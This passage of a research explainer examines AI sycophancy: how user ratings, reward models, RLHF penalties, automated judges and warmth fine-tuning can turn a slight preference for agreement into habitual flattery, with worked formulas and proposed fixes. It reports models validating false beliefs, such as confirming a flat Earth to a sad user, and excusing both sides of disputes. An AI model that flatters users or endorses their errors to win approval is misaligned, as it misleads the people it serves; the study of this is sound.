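In its summary of the study, Anthropic says that users view such exchanges favourably in the moment but tend to rate the exchanges poorly when they appear to have acted on them. The study compared ratings of different conversations, not earlier and later ratings of the same one, so it does not show that individual users changed their minds.

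The low ratings also result partly from how the researchers identified these cases. One sign that a user's actions had been distorted was an expression of regret, such as "it wasn't me" from someone who had sent a message that Claude wrote. A person who types that is likely to press thumbs-down. The researchers couldn't detect regret in users who never returned to the conversation, and they had little reason to count users who were happy with the result. The study therefore can't show how often people regret following Claude's advice.

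The high ratings from users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs are more worrying. These users had probably not discovered the mistake, so they had no reason to complain. A developer who relied on ratings would have counted these conversations as successes.

The study has other limits. Users who look for agreement may rate all replies generously, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more sceptical one. Over 95% of the model's grades were within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. A reply that counts as disempowering is also not always harmful. In one invented example, an overwhelmed user who has not eaten asks the chatbot to "just decide for me". A reply telling the user to stop working and eat counted as disempowering, while one that gave the same advice but handed back the decision did not. Many people would reasonably prefer the first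 reply.

Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 conversations designed to elicit disempowering replies from a chatbot, generated 32 replies to each, and used the reward model to select among them. The selected replies were disempowering about as often as the rest. Users' ratings clearly favoured disempowering replies, whereas the reward model showed no clear preference for or against them.

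### Who rates and when

Anthropic describes the people who rate conversations as self-selected, and expects their ratings to over-represent exchanges that were notably helpful or bad. In their accounts, neither company gives the share of conversations that users rate. If most users never rate a conversation, the ratings may not reflect most users' opinions.

The invented example below shows how this could favour flattery. Two versions of a chatbot each have 10,000 users. One in 20 users with strong feelings leaves a rating, compared with one in 200 users whose feelings are mild.

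| Users' reaction | Frank version | Flattering version |
|---|---|---|
| Delighted | 1,000 users, 50 thumbs-up | 2,000 users, 100 thumbs-up |
| Mildly satisfied | 8,000 users, 40 thumbs-up | 3,000 users, 15 thumbs-up |
| Mildly put off | No users | 4,400 users, 22 thumbs-down |
| Angry | 1,000 users, 50 thumbs-down | 600 users, 30 thumbs-down |
| **Satisfied users** | **90%** | **50%** |
| **Positive ratings** | **64%** | **69%** |

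The flattering version gets better ratings even though it satisfies far fewer people. Assigning users to the two versions at random, as in an A/B test, makes the two groups similar but doesn't prevent this, because the users in each group still decide whether to leave a rating.

Selection also makes trends hard to interpret. The share of positive ratings for Claude rose from 73% in December 2024 to 84% in October 2025. Claude may have become more useful, but the people rating it or the kinds of conversation they rated may also have changed. Over roughly the same period, moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common in the rated conversations. Sharma and colleagues can't tell whether this was because of changes in Claude, its users or what they chose to rate. As models make fewer basic errors, for example, users may report fewer failed coding tasks, which would make personal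 conversations a larger share of the sample.

Even if everyone left a rating, they could do so before knowing how the advice turned out. A thumbs-up given within a minute stays in the data even if the advice turns out badly a month later.

### Objections to cooler models

A few months after the failed update, OpenAI faced the opposite complaint when it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and many users found the new model cold. They protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. In September the company confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models during emotional conversations, regardless of which one the user had chosen. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026.

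OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4o's sycophantic April update months before the protests, so the protesters were asking for the version that remained. That version also had a reputation for people-pleasing, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026).

Two studies examined what the protesters wrote. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work or other tasks. Many users also resented losing the choice of model, and one wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to."

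*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) covers 61,846 posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping the model or opposing the changes, 37% mentioned trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship. About 31% mentioned the model's conversational style or the quality of its replies, 29% users' rights, and 28% the lack of an equal replacement. A language model sorted the posts, and Wu has so far checked only the coding of reasons, on a sample of 200.

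Neither study shows how common these views were. Lai's posts came from 381 accounts and Wu's from 6,270, and people who preferred GPT-5 had little reason to use the hashtag. OpenAI justified the retirement by saying that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day, which Fortune (2026) put at about 100,000 people. This figure has the opposite bias, because OpenAI had restored the model only for paying subscribers. Most users couldn't choose it, so the figure is weak evidence of what they would have preferred.

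### Attachment to flattery or to support

On one view, the protesters missed being flattered. In experiments, people trusted a model more and were more eager to use it again when it took their side, and they often mistook its agreement for objectivity. People who describe GPT-4o as understanding may therefore be remembering how often it agreed with them. Wu notes that OpenAI had presented lower emotional reliance as one of GPT-5's improvements, so from the company's point of view some of the discomfort was a sign of progress.

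On the other view, users had lost something that helped them. Lai quotes one person who used GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business and another who said it had saved them from anxiety and depression. Nobody has verified these accounts, but neither person needed flattery to benefit in the way they describe. People can want patience and a familiar manner without wanting to hear that they are always right. Some complaints had nothing to do with warmth. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) includes a comment from a user who found that the new model struggled with reasoning and contradicted itself.

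In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested whether newer models were in fact less empathetic. They ran 14 scripted emotional conversations five times each with GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, and an automated judge scored the replies out of 10.

| Average score | GPT-4o | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.28 |

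The models did not differ significantly in empathy, but GPT-5-mini was better at recognising a crisis and worse at avoiding unsafe advice. In a conversation with a minor who self-harmed, GPT-4o scored 3.6 for recognising the crisis in the early turns, while GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8. So a model that people remember as caring could miss signs that a user was in danger.

The protesters may still have noticed a real change. The test used GPT-5-mini, which is smaller than the GPT-5 that replaced GPT-4o for many of them, and every model in the test had instructions to be warm. The empathy scores were also so close to the maximum that there was little room for a difference to show, and the Keemans' own company made the judge. Most importantly, a scripted conversation can't reproduce months of shared jokes and habits.

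A blind trial with former GPT-4o users would be more informative. Researchers could give them several weeks with each of two models that are warm and remember their history, one that disagrees when it should and one that always takes their side. If users were as happy with the model that disagrees, they probably valued the support more than the flattery.

OpenAI has acted on user feedback without waiting for such evidence. It says that feedback from some paying users, who preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth", directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Techzine reported that the company also promised fewer "overly cautious or preachy responses". In 2026, OpenAI revised the tone of its standard model again with GPT-5.3 Instant, citing user feedback about problems that it said benchmarks don't always reveal.

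## How training can enlarge a small preference for validation

When two replies in Chatbot Arena differed in agreeability, voters chose the more agreeable one about 59% of the time. A chatbot trained on such a weak preference can still end up agreeing with almost everyone, because training pushes the model towards whatever scores highest rather than matching how often raters chose each kind of reply. Other rewards and a penalty for changing the model limit this push. OpenAI believes that new training signals in its failed GPT-4o update weakened the one that had been limiting sycophancy, which suggests how much these limits matter.

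### Reward against drift

A reward model is accurate only for replies similar to those it learned from. If a chatbot changes too much, it may find strange replies that score well but that no rater would choose. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual safeguard, which is to subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model:

objective = average reward − β × drift

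Drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(new probability / old probability) over the replies the new model writes. A reply that has become ten times as likely contributes ln 10, or about 2.3. The number β sets how strongly training penalizes drift. A higher β keeps the model closer to the original, even when more drift would increase the reward.

The model that does best on this objective follows a simple rule:

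new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward/β)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to": after the multiplication, all the probabilities are scaled so that they add up to one.

To see where the rule comes from, suppose that training moves a sliver of probability from reply B to reply A. The average reward changes in proportion to rA − rB, the difference between their scores. The penalty changes in proportion to β times the difference between ln(new/old) for A and ln(new/old) for B. Moving more probability pays off until the gain and the cost are equal, which happens when

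new odds of A over B = old odds × exp((rA − rB)/β)

Under the Bradley–Terry model, exp(rA − rB) is the odds that raters choose A over B. Training therefore multiplies the model's original odds of producing A rather than B by the raters' odds if β is 1, and by the raters' odds to the tenth power if β is 0.1.

### An example from Chatbot Arena

The chosen reply was more agreeable in 28.4% of Chatbot Arena pairs and less agreeable in 19.8%, and the rest were ties. Excluding ties, the odds in favour of the more agreeable reply are 28.4/19.8, or 1.43, which corresponds to a reward difference of ln 1.43, or 0.36.

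Suppose that 20% of a model's replies to some kind of message are agreeable, and that these score 0.36 higher than the rest. Before training, the odds of an agreeable reply are 20 to 80, or 0.25. With β at 1, training multiplies the odds by 1.43. This raises the odds to 0.36, so about 26% of the replies are agreeable. With β at 0.1, the multiplier is 1.43 to the tenth power, or about 37. This raises the odds to about 9.2, so 90% of the replies are agreeable.

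The table repeats the calculation for other values of β and for Community Alignment, where the split was only 15.8% to 14.3%.

| β | Agreeable share with Chatbot Arena's preference | Agreeable share with Community Alignment's preference |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 26% | 22% |
| 0.5 | 34% | 23% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 29% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 40% |

Even a preference close to a coin toss doubles the agreeable share when β is 0.1. This is an ordinary setting, which Rafailov and colleagues used by default, with 0.5 for summarising text. Their method trains the chatbot directly on raters' choices, without a separate reward model, but is designed to reach the same optimum. The effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards, since doubling both leaves the result unchanged. The example measures reward in log-odds, as their method does.

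Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, consider two replies, one of which raters prefer by 51% to 49%. A model trained only to maximise reward, with no penalty, gives the majority's choice every time. They call this complete loss of minority preferences "preference collapse". They show that training with the usual penalty can also enlarge an imbalance, even if the reward model captures raters' preferences perfectly, so a more accurate reward model would not solve the problem.

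Xiao and colleagues propose a different penalty, which rewards variety so that the model gives each reply as often as raters would prefer it. In tests on two small open models, it reduced the mismatch between replies and preferences by about 29% and 41%. Matching would prevent a slight preference for validation from becoming a near-certainty, but it would not remove the preference. If an agreeable reply's reward were 0.36 higher than a frank one's, the model would still choose the agreeable reply 59% of the time.

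### What "all else equal" leaves out

The rise from 20% to 90% assumes that agreeable and frank replies are otherwise equal. If frank replies instead get an extra 0.5 for being more accurate, agreeable replies score 0.14 lower overall, and with β at 0.1 their share falls from 20% to about 6%. Training enlarges a small preference for accuracy as readily as a small preference for agreement.

The figure of 0.36 is also rough. It includes agreement with true claims, and it gives a choice between implicit and explicit validation the same weight as a choice between a challenge and praise. If we count only the replies that Bhattacharjee and colleagues' grader flagged for inappropriate agreement, the difference in Chatbot Arena is 0.21. With β at 0.1, that would raise a 20% share to 68%. In Community Alignment the difference is about 0.015, which would raise the share only to 23%.

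Real training may also stop well before the optimum. Xiao and colleagues note that OpenAI appears to use early stopping as one way to limit these effects. The example therefore shows how a weak preference can become a strong habit, but not how agreeable any particular chatbot will be.

### When agreement with mistakes grows

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, drop the assumption that all agreeable replies earn the same bonus. They consider messages in which the user holds a false belief, and divide the possible replies into those that agree with it and those that correct it. Let M be the average of exp(reward/β) over the replies the original model would write. At the optimum, agreement is more common than before training exactly when

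M for agreeing replies > M for correcting replies

The size of the change depends on p, the share of replies that agreed before training:

change in share = p(1 − p) × (M for agreeing − M for correcting) / M for all replies

In the Chatbot Arena example with β at 1, this is 0.2 × 0.8 × (1.43 − 1)/1.09, or about 0.06, which is the rise from 20% to 26%. (The paper uses β for the inverse of the quantity here, so a higher β there means stronger pressure towards reward.)

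If the original model almost never agrees with a mistake, p(1 − p) is close to zero. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model confident in its knowledge is effectively protected, but that protection weakens as optimization pressure increases. With a reward difference of 0.36 and β at 0.1, a model that initially agreed with 1% of mistakes would end up agreeing with 27%, while one that started at 0.1% would stay below 4%.

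The condition reduces to a comparison of average rewards when β is high, but when β is low, a few high-scoring replies can matter more than the average because the exponential weights them heavily. Suppose that every agreeing reply scores 1, while nine in ten corrections score 0 and the tenth scores 5. Corrections average 0.5, so training with a high β makes agreement more common. With β at 1, however, M is about 2.7 for agreeing replies and 15.7 for corrections, so training makes corrections more common.

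This could help with a message like the one about Dana. Most frank replies to it might annoy raters, but if the model sometimes writes a tactful one that they love, strong training could make that its usual reply. It could do the same for an unusually charming piece of flattery. The outcome depends partly on whether the original model ever writes a really good correction that the reward model would score highly.

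### From raters' choices to rewards

Agreeing replies can also earn a lower average reward than correcting ones even when they win most comparisons. Shapira and colleagues consider every possible pairing of an agreeing reply with a correcting one and convert the raters' preference in each pair into log-odds. If the Bradley–Terry model fits the raters' choices, agreeing replies earn a higher average reward only when these log-odds average above zero.

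Suppose the agreeing reply gets 60% of the votes in nine pairings out of ten, but only 1% in the tenth, where agreeing would encourage something dangerous. Agreement wins 54% of all votes, but its average log-odds are slightly negative, because they are 0.41 in each of the nine pairings and −4.6 in the tenth. Chatbot Arena voters' overall preference for agreeable replies therefore doesn't prove that a reward model trained on their votes would favour agreement with mistakes. That also depends on how firmly voters reject the worst cases.

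Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using messages in which a user suggests a wrong answer to a factual question or doubts the model's earlier answer. For each message, they generated 64 agreeing replies and 64 corrections, and scored them with public reward models trained on human choices. The agreeing replies had the higher average score for roughly 30% to 40% of messages.

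The reward models favoured correction most of the time, as raters had in earlier tests with common misconceptions. But training shapes a chatbot's replies to each kind of message separately. A chatbot could become more accurate in responding to most mistakes but more sycophantic about the rest, and an overall accuracy score might not show the increase in sycophancy.

The researchers then had another model write several replies to each message and used a reward model to pick the best. Picking from a larger set made agreement more common for messages where the reward model had favoured agreement, and less common where it had favoured correction. This fits the theory, but the researchers had used the same reward model to sort the messages. The test therefore shows that the reward model's preferences carry over to another model's replies, but not where those preferences came from. In a separate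 comparison, a model was more sycophantic after RLHF than before.

The reward gaps may also partly reflect style. The agreeing replies came from a model told to support the user, and the corrections from one told to put accuracy first. Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or for how positive the replies sounded, so the reward models may sometimes have given higher scores for an encouraging tone rather than for agreement.

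### A penalty for agreeing with false beliefs

Their proposed correction is to subtract a penalty, λ, from the reward of any reply that agrees with a false belief. In the notation used here, the smallest penalty that prevents an increase is

λ = β × ln(M for agreeing replies / M for correcting replies)

or zero if the result is negative. When all agreeing replies have the same bonus of 0.36, the penalty is also 0.36 and cancels it exactly. The trained model then agrees with mistakes as often as the original did. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the models that meet this limit, theirs stays closest to what ordinary RLHF would have produced. Raters' other preferences survive, so training still favours a clear correction over a clumsy one.

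The penalty only stops agreement from growing, so an already sycophantic model would stay that way. Calculating a separate penalty for every message would also take a lot of computation, so they suggest a single one that works on average. They have not trained a chatbot this way, but they cite an earlier study by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy when a reward model picked the best of several replies.

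A larger difficulty is that the penalty needs a reliable way to detect agreement, and training would favor any form of agreement the detector missed. A chatbot might learn to endorse users through its choice of emphasis, without stating that they are right. Developers also have to know which beliefs are false. They can look up a medical fact, but somebody would have to judge the quarrel with Dana before deciding whether "You were right to speak up" deserved a penalty.

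### Automated judges can favour flattery more than people do

Shapira and colleagues think their analysis supports replacing some human feedback with explicit rules or supervision by other models. But those models may reward flattery even more than people do. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared people's choices with those of four reward models and three automated judges: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

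The sycophancy test used 100 generated questions that contained an opinion, such as whether modern art is "just lazy compared to classical techniques". GPT-4o rewrote an answer to each question to make it more sycophantic, then rewrote the result to remove the sycophancy. Because both versions had been rewritten, other side effects of rewriting were less likely to decide the comparison. Three people judged each pair, and the majority verdict counted.

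The automated judges preferred the sycophantic version about 75% to 85% of the time, while people and the reward models each chose it about half the time. If a judge in the earlier example picked the agreeable reply 80% of the time (odds of 4 to 1), training on its choices would, all else equal, raise that reply's share from 20% to 50%, even with β at 1. With an even split, the share would stay at 20%.

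The true gap between judges and people may be somewhat smaller. People could call a pair a tie, and the researchers counted a pair against the sycophantic version unless a majority preferred it. With only 100 pairs, the human figure is also uncertain by about 10 points either way. Finally, the participants were outside observers, who may be less easily flattered than recipients.

The reward models' average was similar to people's, but they disagreed with the human majority on about 41% of the sycophancy pairs, compared with about half if both had chosen at random. A reward model can thus reward sycophancy about as often as people do, but often in different cases, including some where most people would object.

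Bharadwaj and colleagues also found that reward models and automated judges chose vague answers over specific ones much more often than people did. The reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs that set a vague answer against a specific one. In one of the paper's illustrations, the specific answer explains that exercise reduces visceral fat and so lowers inflammation and the risk of diabetes, while the vague one lists general benefits, such as that exercise "supports health". The questions were mostly about language-technology research, and no pair combined vagueness with flattery. Still, a developer who replaces human raters with such a judge could end up rewarding both vagueness and flattery, which together make up low-content validation.

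The reward models may have learned some of these habits by exaggerating patterns in their training data. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one reply contained jargon, that reply was chosen 54.4% of the time. In the experiment, the reward models preferred jargon far more strongly than people did. A small imbalance in the data can therefore grow while a reward model is learning, before anyone uses it to train a chatbot.

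Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct the reward models with extra training pairs, in which the rejected reply had been given more of the unwanted feature. This brought the models' choices much closer to people's on vagueness and jargon. But on sycophancy, disagreement with people rose from 40.6% to 44.4%, because the reward models already chose sycophantic replies less often than people did and the extra training lowered that rate further. Whether that is a failure depends on the goal, since a developer who wants less flattery than raters would choose should not measure success by agreement with raters.

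### Kind-sounding instructions for a judge

An automated judge usually works from a rubric, a written list of what to reward. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether a rubric about a harmless-sounding value could make a chatbot more sycophantic. They started with 3,602 values, based on a catalogue of those seen in real conversations with AI, and selected 20 likely to make a judge favour sycophantic replies. These included supportiveness, empathy and social harmony.

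Claude Opus then wrote a rubric for each value from instructions that did not mention sycophancy. Under some of these rubrics, the judge was still meant to reward it. The supportiveness rubric favoured replies that "validate their views", and the social harmony rubric favoured avoiding contentious corrections even when the user had the facts wrong. For comparison, each value also had a "suppressed" rubric that favoured its opposite.

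The researchers trained a separate copy of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with each of the 40 rubrics, using the judge's scores as the reward. After 1,000 steps, they tested each copy on messages designed to invite agreement.

| Rubric used in training | Rate of inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| Value emphasised | 39.88% |
| Neutral | 37.89% |
| Value suppressed | 36.93% |

On average, emphasising a value produced 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than suppressing it. The difference was positive for all 20 values and largest for supportiveness, at about 6 points. The average difference grew during training, from 0.34 points after 10 steps to 1.07 after 250, 1.66 after 500 and 2.95 after 1,000. It was still growing when the experiment ended, so longer training might have produced a larger effect.

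The emphasised rubrics account for about two points of the gap, compared with the neutral one. This is much smaller than the jump from 20% to 90% in the formula's example. The model may still have been far from the optimum after a thousand steps, and the rubrics also rewarded qualities unrelated to agreement. The experiment supports the idea that training gradually enlarges a preference, but not that the increase must be large.

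The study also can't show how often this happens by accident. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose the 20 values because they seemed likely to cause trouble. When they tried 20 random values, some raised sycophancy and others lowered it. The practical danger is in how a rubric defines its terms. A rubric for supportiveness could just as well reward a reply that takes the user's problem seriously and helps with it, including by pointing out a mistake.

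### Training for warmth

A model can also become more sycophantic without any ratings. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example replies. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations in a warmer style, while keeping their meaning and factual accuracy. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies, from the small Llama-8b to GPT-4o.

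The warm models made more mistakes on questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models' error rates on these questions ranged from 4% to 35%. Warmth training raised error rates by 7.43 percentage points on average, with the largest increase, 8.6 points, on medical questions. The paper's abstract gives a larger increase of 10 to 30 points.

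The researchers also added a personal remark to each question to see whether the user's situation mattered.

| What the user's message added | Extra errors in the warm models |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.43 points |
| Sadness | 11.9 points |
| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.24 points |

Anger, happiness and closeness to the model made no significant difference. The warm models' error rate was also 11 points higher than the originals' when users suggested a wrong answer, and 12.1 points higher when the wrong suggestion came with an emotional remark. In one example, a user who feels down and thinks the Earth is flat gets sympathy, then confirmation that it is flat.

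Any fine-tuning can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, and were consistently lower than the warm models'. Fine-tuning alone therefore does not explain the warm models' increase in errors. The warm models also wrote shorter replies, but adjusting for length only reduced the average increase from 7.43 to 6.99 points, so length explains little of the increase.

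It is less clear which part of "warmth" made the model less accurate. The warm style included empathy, informal wording, words such as "we", and validating language. A model trained on many validating phrases may learn to validate claims as well as feelings, so the study doesn't show that a kind tone alone makes a model less accurate. Researchers could test this by training one model on friendly replies that never validate, and another on friendly replies that disagree with the user.

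Instructing a model to be warm had similar effects to training it to be warm, but they were weaker and less consistent. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest two reasons why warmth and error go together. People often soften or withhold the truth to be kind, so the text that models learn from may link warmth with inaccuracy. Raters may also have rewarded warmth over correctness in earlier training, in which case the new training would strengthen a tendency the models already had. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and commercial developers may use more elaborate training that avoids some of the errors.

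Standard tests would probably not have revealed that the warm models had become least reliable with users who were sad. The warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, apart from a drop in broad knowledge for Llama-8b, and they refused harmful requests about as often.

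## Rating and review methods that separate warmth from substance

Developers who want a chatbot to be both kind and accurate need to know which of the two a rater is rewarding. Seven corrections could help by changing which replies raters compare, what questions they answer, who they are, when they answer, or how developers turn the answers into a training signal. Researchers have tried several of these on length, confidence and factual errors, but seldom on validation that says little.

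### Matched rewrites

The simplest way to isolate tone is to show raters two versions of a reply with the same content. For the advice about Dana, a language model could remove "I'm sorry, that must have stung" and keep everything else. If raters then chose the warm version in 58 of 100 comparisons, the tone would explain the preference.

A model that changes a reply's tone also tends to fix typos, tidy the layout or alter the length. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) found that such side effects can badly distort estimates of what a reward model rewards. To correct for this, they rewrite each reply twice and compare the two rewrites. In the invented example below, warmth raises the reward model's score by 0.3 and the typos lower it by 0.4.

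| Version | Tone | Typos | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reply | Warm | Yes | 1.0 |
| Cold rewrite of the original | Cold | No | 1.1 |
| Warm rewrite of the cold version | Warm | No | 1.4 |

Comparing the original with the cold rewrite would suggest that warmth lowers the score by 0.1. Neither rewrite has typos, so the difference between them gives the correct value of 0.3. Bharadwaj and colleagues used a similar double rewrite in their test of flattery.

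The method works if the rewriter makes the same unintended changes in both directions, and if those changes affect the score equally whatever the tone. The first condition could easily fail when the rewriter changes a reply's warmth. A model that makes a reply colder may cut a gentle suggestion along with the sympathy, while one that makes it warmer may add an endorsement such as "You had every right to be angry", and these changes would not cancel out.

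Removing a quality also seems harder than adding one. In *RewardExplainer* (2026), an automated judge gave plain rewrites 9.4 out of 10 for adding an attribute but only 8.0 for removing it. An evidence-guided method raised the removal score to 9.3. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) similarly instructs the rewriter to identify which elements of a reply produce the attribute, change only those, and then check that everything else is the same.

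Rewriting takes little effort, but automated judges have their own biases, so people should check each pair of versions. For example, someone who doesn't know the test's purpose could list every claim and suggestion in each version, and the researchers could discard pairs whose lists differ.

### A warmth term in the scores

Developers who already have thousands of votes can estimate the effect of tone without rewriting anything. In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added style to the Bradley–Terry model that turns the site's votes into scores. With a term for warmth, the formula becomes

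P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(qA − qB + γ(wA − wB))))

Suppose a reply's score is q + γw, where q is quality apart from warmth, w is warmth, and γ is how much one unit of warmth adds to the score. If a warm reply beats a neutral one 60% of the time, the difference in their scores is the log of the odds, ln(60/40), or about 0.41. If the warm reply has one extra unit of warmth and γ is 0.3, subtracting warmth's contribution leaves 0.11. The expected win rate falls to 1/(1 + exp(−0.11)), or about 53%. A developer could estimate γ while training a reward model, then leave out the warmth term when scoring the chatbot's replies.

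Li and colleagues did this for length and formatting, but they gave one quality score to each chatbot rather than to each reply. They divided the difference in length between two answers by their combined length, so answers of 20 and 40 tokens (words or parts of words) differ by 0.33, while answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 0.02. Length had the largest effect of the features they tested. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini dropped below most of the leading models of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

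Arena's *Sentiment Control* extended the method to emojis and tone in 2025, with a Gemini model classifying each chatbot's tone from very negative to very positive. Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Adjusting for tone moved expressive models such as Grok-3 down the rankings and the more neutral Claude 3.7 up. Very negative replies also beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some users ask a chatbot to insult them as a joke.

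Those users got what they asked for, so the tone was part of what made the reply good. Tone also improves a reply when a frightened user needs a calm answer, or when someone reads the criticism that follows because the opening was kind. A warmth term would remove all of this as if it were bias.

The term can also remove credit for useful content. If warm replies more often include a practical suggestion and the formula has no term for suggestions, the estimate of γ will include part of the suggestions' value. If only half of the 0.3 in the example reflects tone, the correct adjustment would leave a win rate of 56%, and the full adjustment would penalise the warm reply for its better advice.

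Using a single value of γ for every request makes both problems worse. Developers could estimate γ separately for factual questions, personal advice and requests for comfort, and decide how much warmth to remove in each case. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) applies a similar idea to the chatbot itself, comparing instructions to be warm everywhere with instructions to use empathy for emotional content and be direct about facts.

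### Separate scores

A rating form can ask about accuracy, usefulness and tone separately instead of asking which reply is better. *When AI Gives Advice* (2025) had experts rate advice on six statements, covering clarity, effectiveness, personalisation, tone, over-pleasing and whether they would use the adviser again. A reply can then score well for tone and still lose marks for over-pleasing.

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2024) provides the best-known evidence for separate scores. Crowd workers checked 900 summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides for ten kinds of error, while other workers gave the same texts an overall score from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the request lowered it much less, so an overall score can hide them.

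But asking raters about each quality separately doesn't guarantee that their answers will be independent. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes paired a prompt with a reply to a different prompt. Workers rightly marked these replies as irrelevant, but also reported more factual errors in them, even though their instructions were to judge facts regardless of the prompt. Their bad overall impression of the replies had affected their answers about accuracy.

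Confidence had a similar effect. The researchers told several models to write either cautiously or assertively, then carefully checked a sample of the replies. Crowd workers underestimated the rate of factual errors by about 5 percentage points in cautious replies and 22 in assertive ones, and the rate of misrepresentations by about 8 and 17 points. A friendly tone might hide mistakes in the same way, though this experiment did not vary friendliness.

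Having different people answer the accuracy question would help, especially if they saw only a plain list of the reply's claims and suggestions. For "You have such integrity", the list would contain one unsupported claim and no suggestions. This would require at least one extra group of raters and someone to prepare the lists.

If developers then combine the scores using the weights that best predict overall preferences, they will restore the bias they were trying to remove. A safer rule is to reject replies that fall below a minimum for accuracy and usefulness, then use tone to choose among the rest.

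### Asking raters for their reasons

Developers could also ask raters to explain their choices, but people can give reasons for choices they never made, which psychologists call choice blindness. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested this with 50 online participants, who each made 20 choices between pairs of replies from the HH-RLHF data. After four of the choices, the page that asked for reasons presented the reply they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants did not object in 182 of these 200 trials.

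| What participants wrote after a swap | Share of trials |
|---|---|
| They objected to the swap | 9% |
| Reasons that fitted the reply they had really chosen | 34.5% |
| Reasons that fitted the swapped reply | 21% |
| Reasons too vague to fit either reply in particular | 35.5% |

The headline figure of 91% makes raters seem more suggestible than they were. In about a third of trials, raters gave reasons that matched their real choice, so they may have written from memory and barely looked at the page. They clearly defended the swapped reply in only about a fifth of trials. The page also showed one reply without a label, which made the swap hard to spot.

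Wu concludes that the preferences behind RLHF are less stable than developers assume. The experiment supports this only indirectly, because each swap came after the participant had chosen, and an ordinary rating system would have stored the original choice. The results do cast doubt on written reasons as evidence of what drove a choice, and more than a third of the reasons were as generic as "Good response. I like it". Showing raters the same pair again a week later, with the positions reversed, would test the stability of their choices more directly.

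Using automated judges is no safer. Wu told language models that the reply they had rejected was much better and that they should reconsider. Across the 13 models with valid data, the median model switched to the rejected reply 91% of the time.

### Claims with known answers

If most users' claims are true, a rater who always rewards agreement will usually be right. Testing such a rater requires some messages with false claims, which researchers label before anyone sees a reply. The useful measure is then

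discernment = approval of agreement with valid claims − approval of agreement with invalid claims

A rater who approves of agreement in 90% of valid cases and 90% of invalid ones scores zero, because the score is the difference between the two rates. A rater who approves of it in 90% of valid cases and 20% of invalid ones scores 70 points.

The same kind of test set works for chatbots. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote 3,298 messages that invite agreement and labelled each one for validity, stakes and the user's openness to criticism. They found that placing a matching profile of the user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models. Tests without a profile may therefore miss some of the sycophancy in products that remember their users.

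Researchers can test for sycophancy in judgements about quarrels, which have no answer to look up, by telling a chatbot the same story from each side. If it tells both people they did nothing wrong, it may be adapting its judgement to whoever is asking. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, used 1,000 such pairs based on Reddit disputes. They allowed the models only two verdicts, at fault or not at fault, so a model that blamed neither party would look sycophantic, a problem that a third option would avoid.

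Their main finding, from November 2026, is that the result depends on how researchers access the model. They tested four models through both consumer websites and the programming interfaces that developers use. Besides the paired disputes, they measured how often replies validated a poster whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault, how often they softened criticism, and how often they accepted the poster's framing. The table combines all four measures.

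| Model | Sycophancy through the programming interface | Sycophancy on the consumer website |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.1% | 57.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.4% | 63.8% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 63.6% | 81.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.3% | 60.5% |

The combined figures obscure a large difference between DeepSeek's programming interface, where it cleared both parties in 82.3% of disputes, and its website, where it did so in 43.0%. ChatGPT cleared both parties 24 percentage points more often on its website than through the interface.

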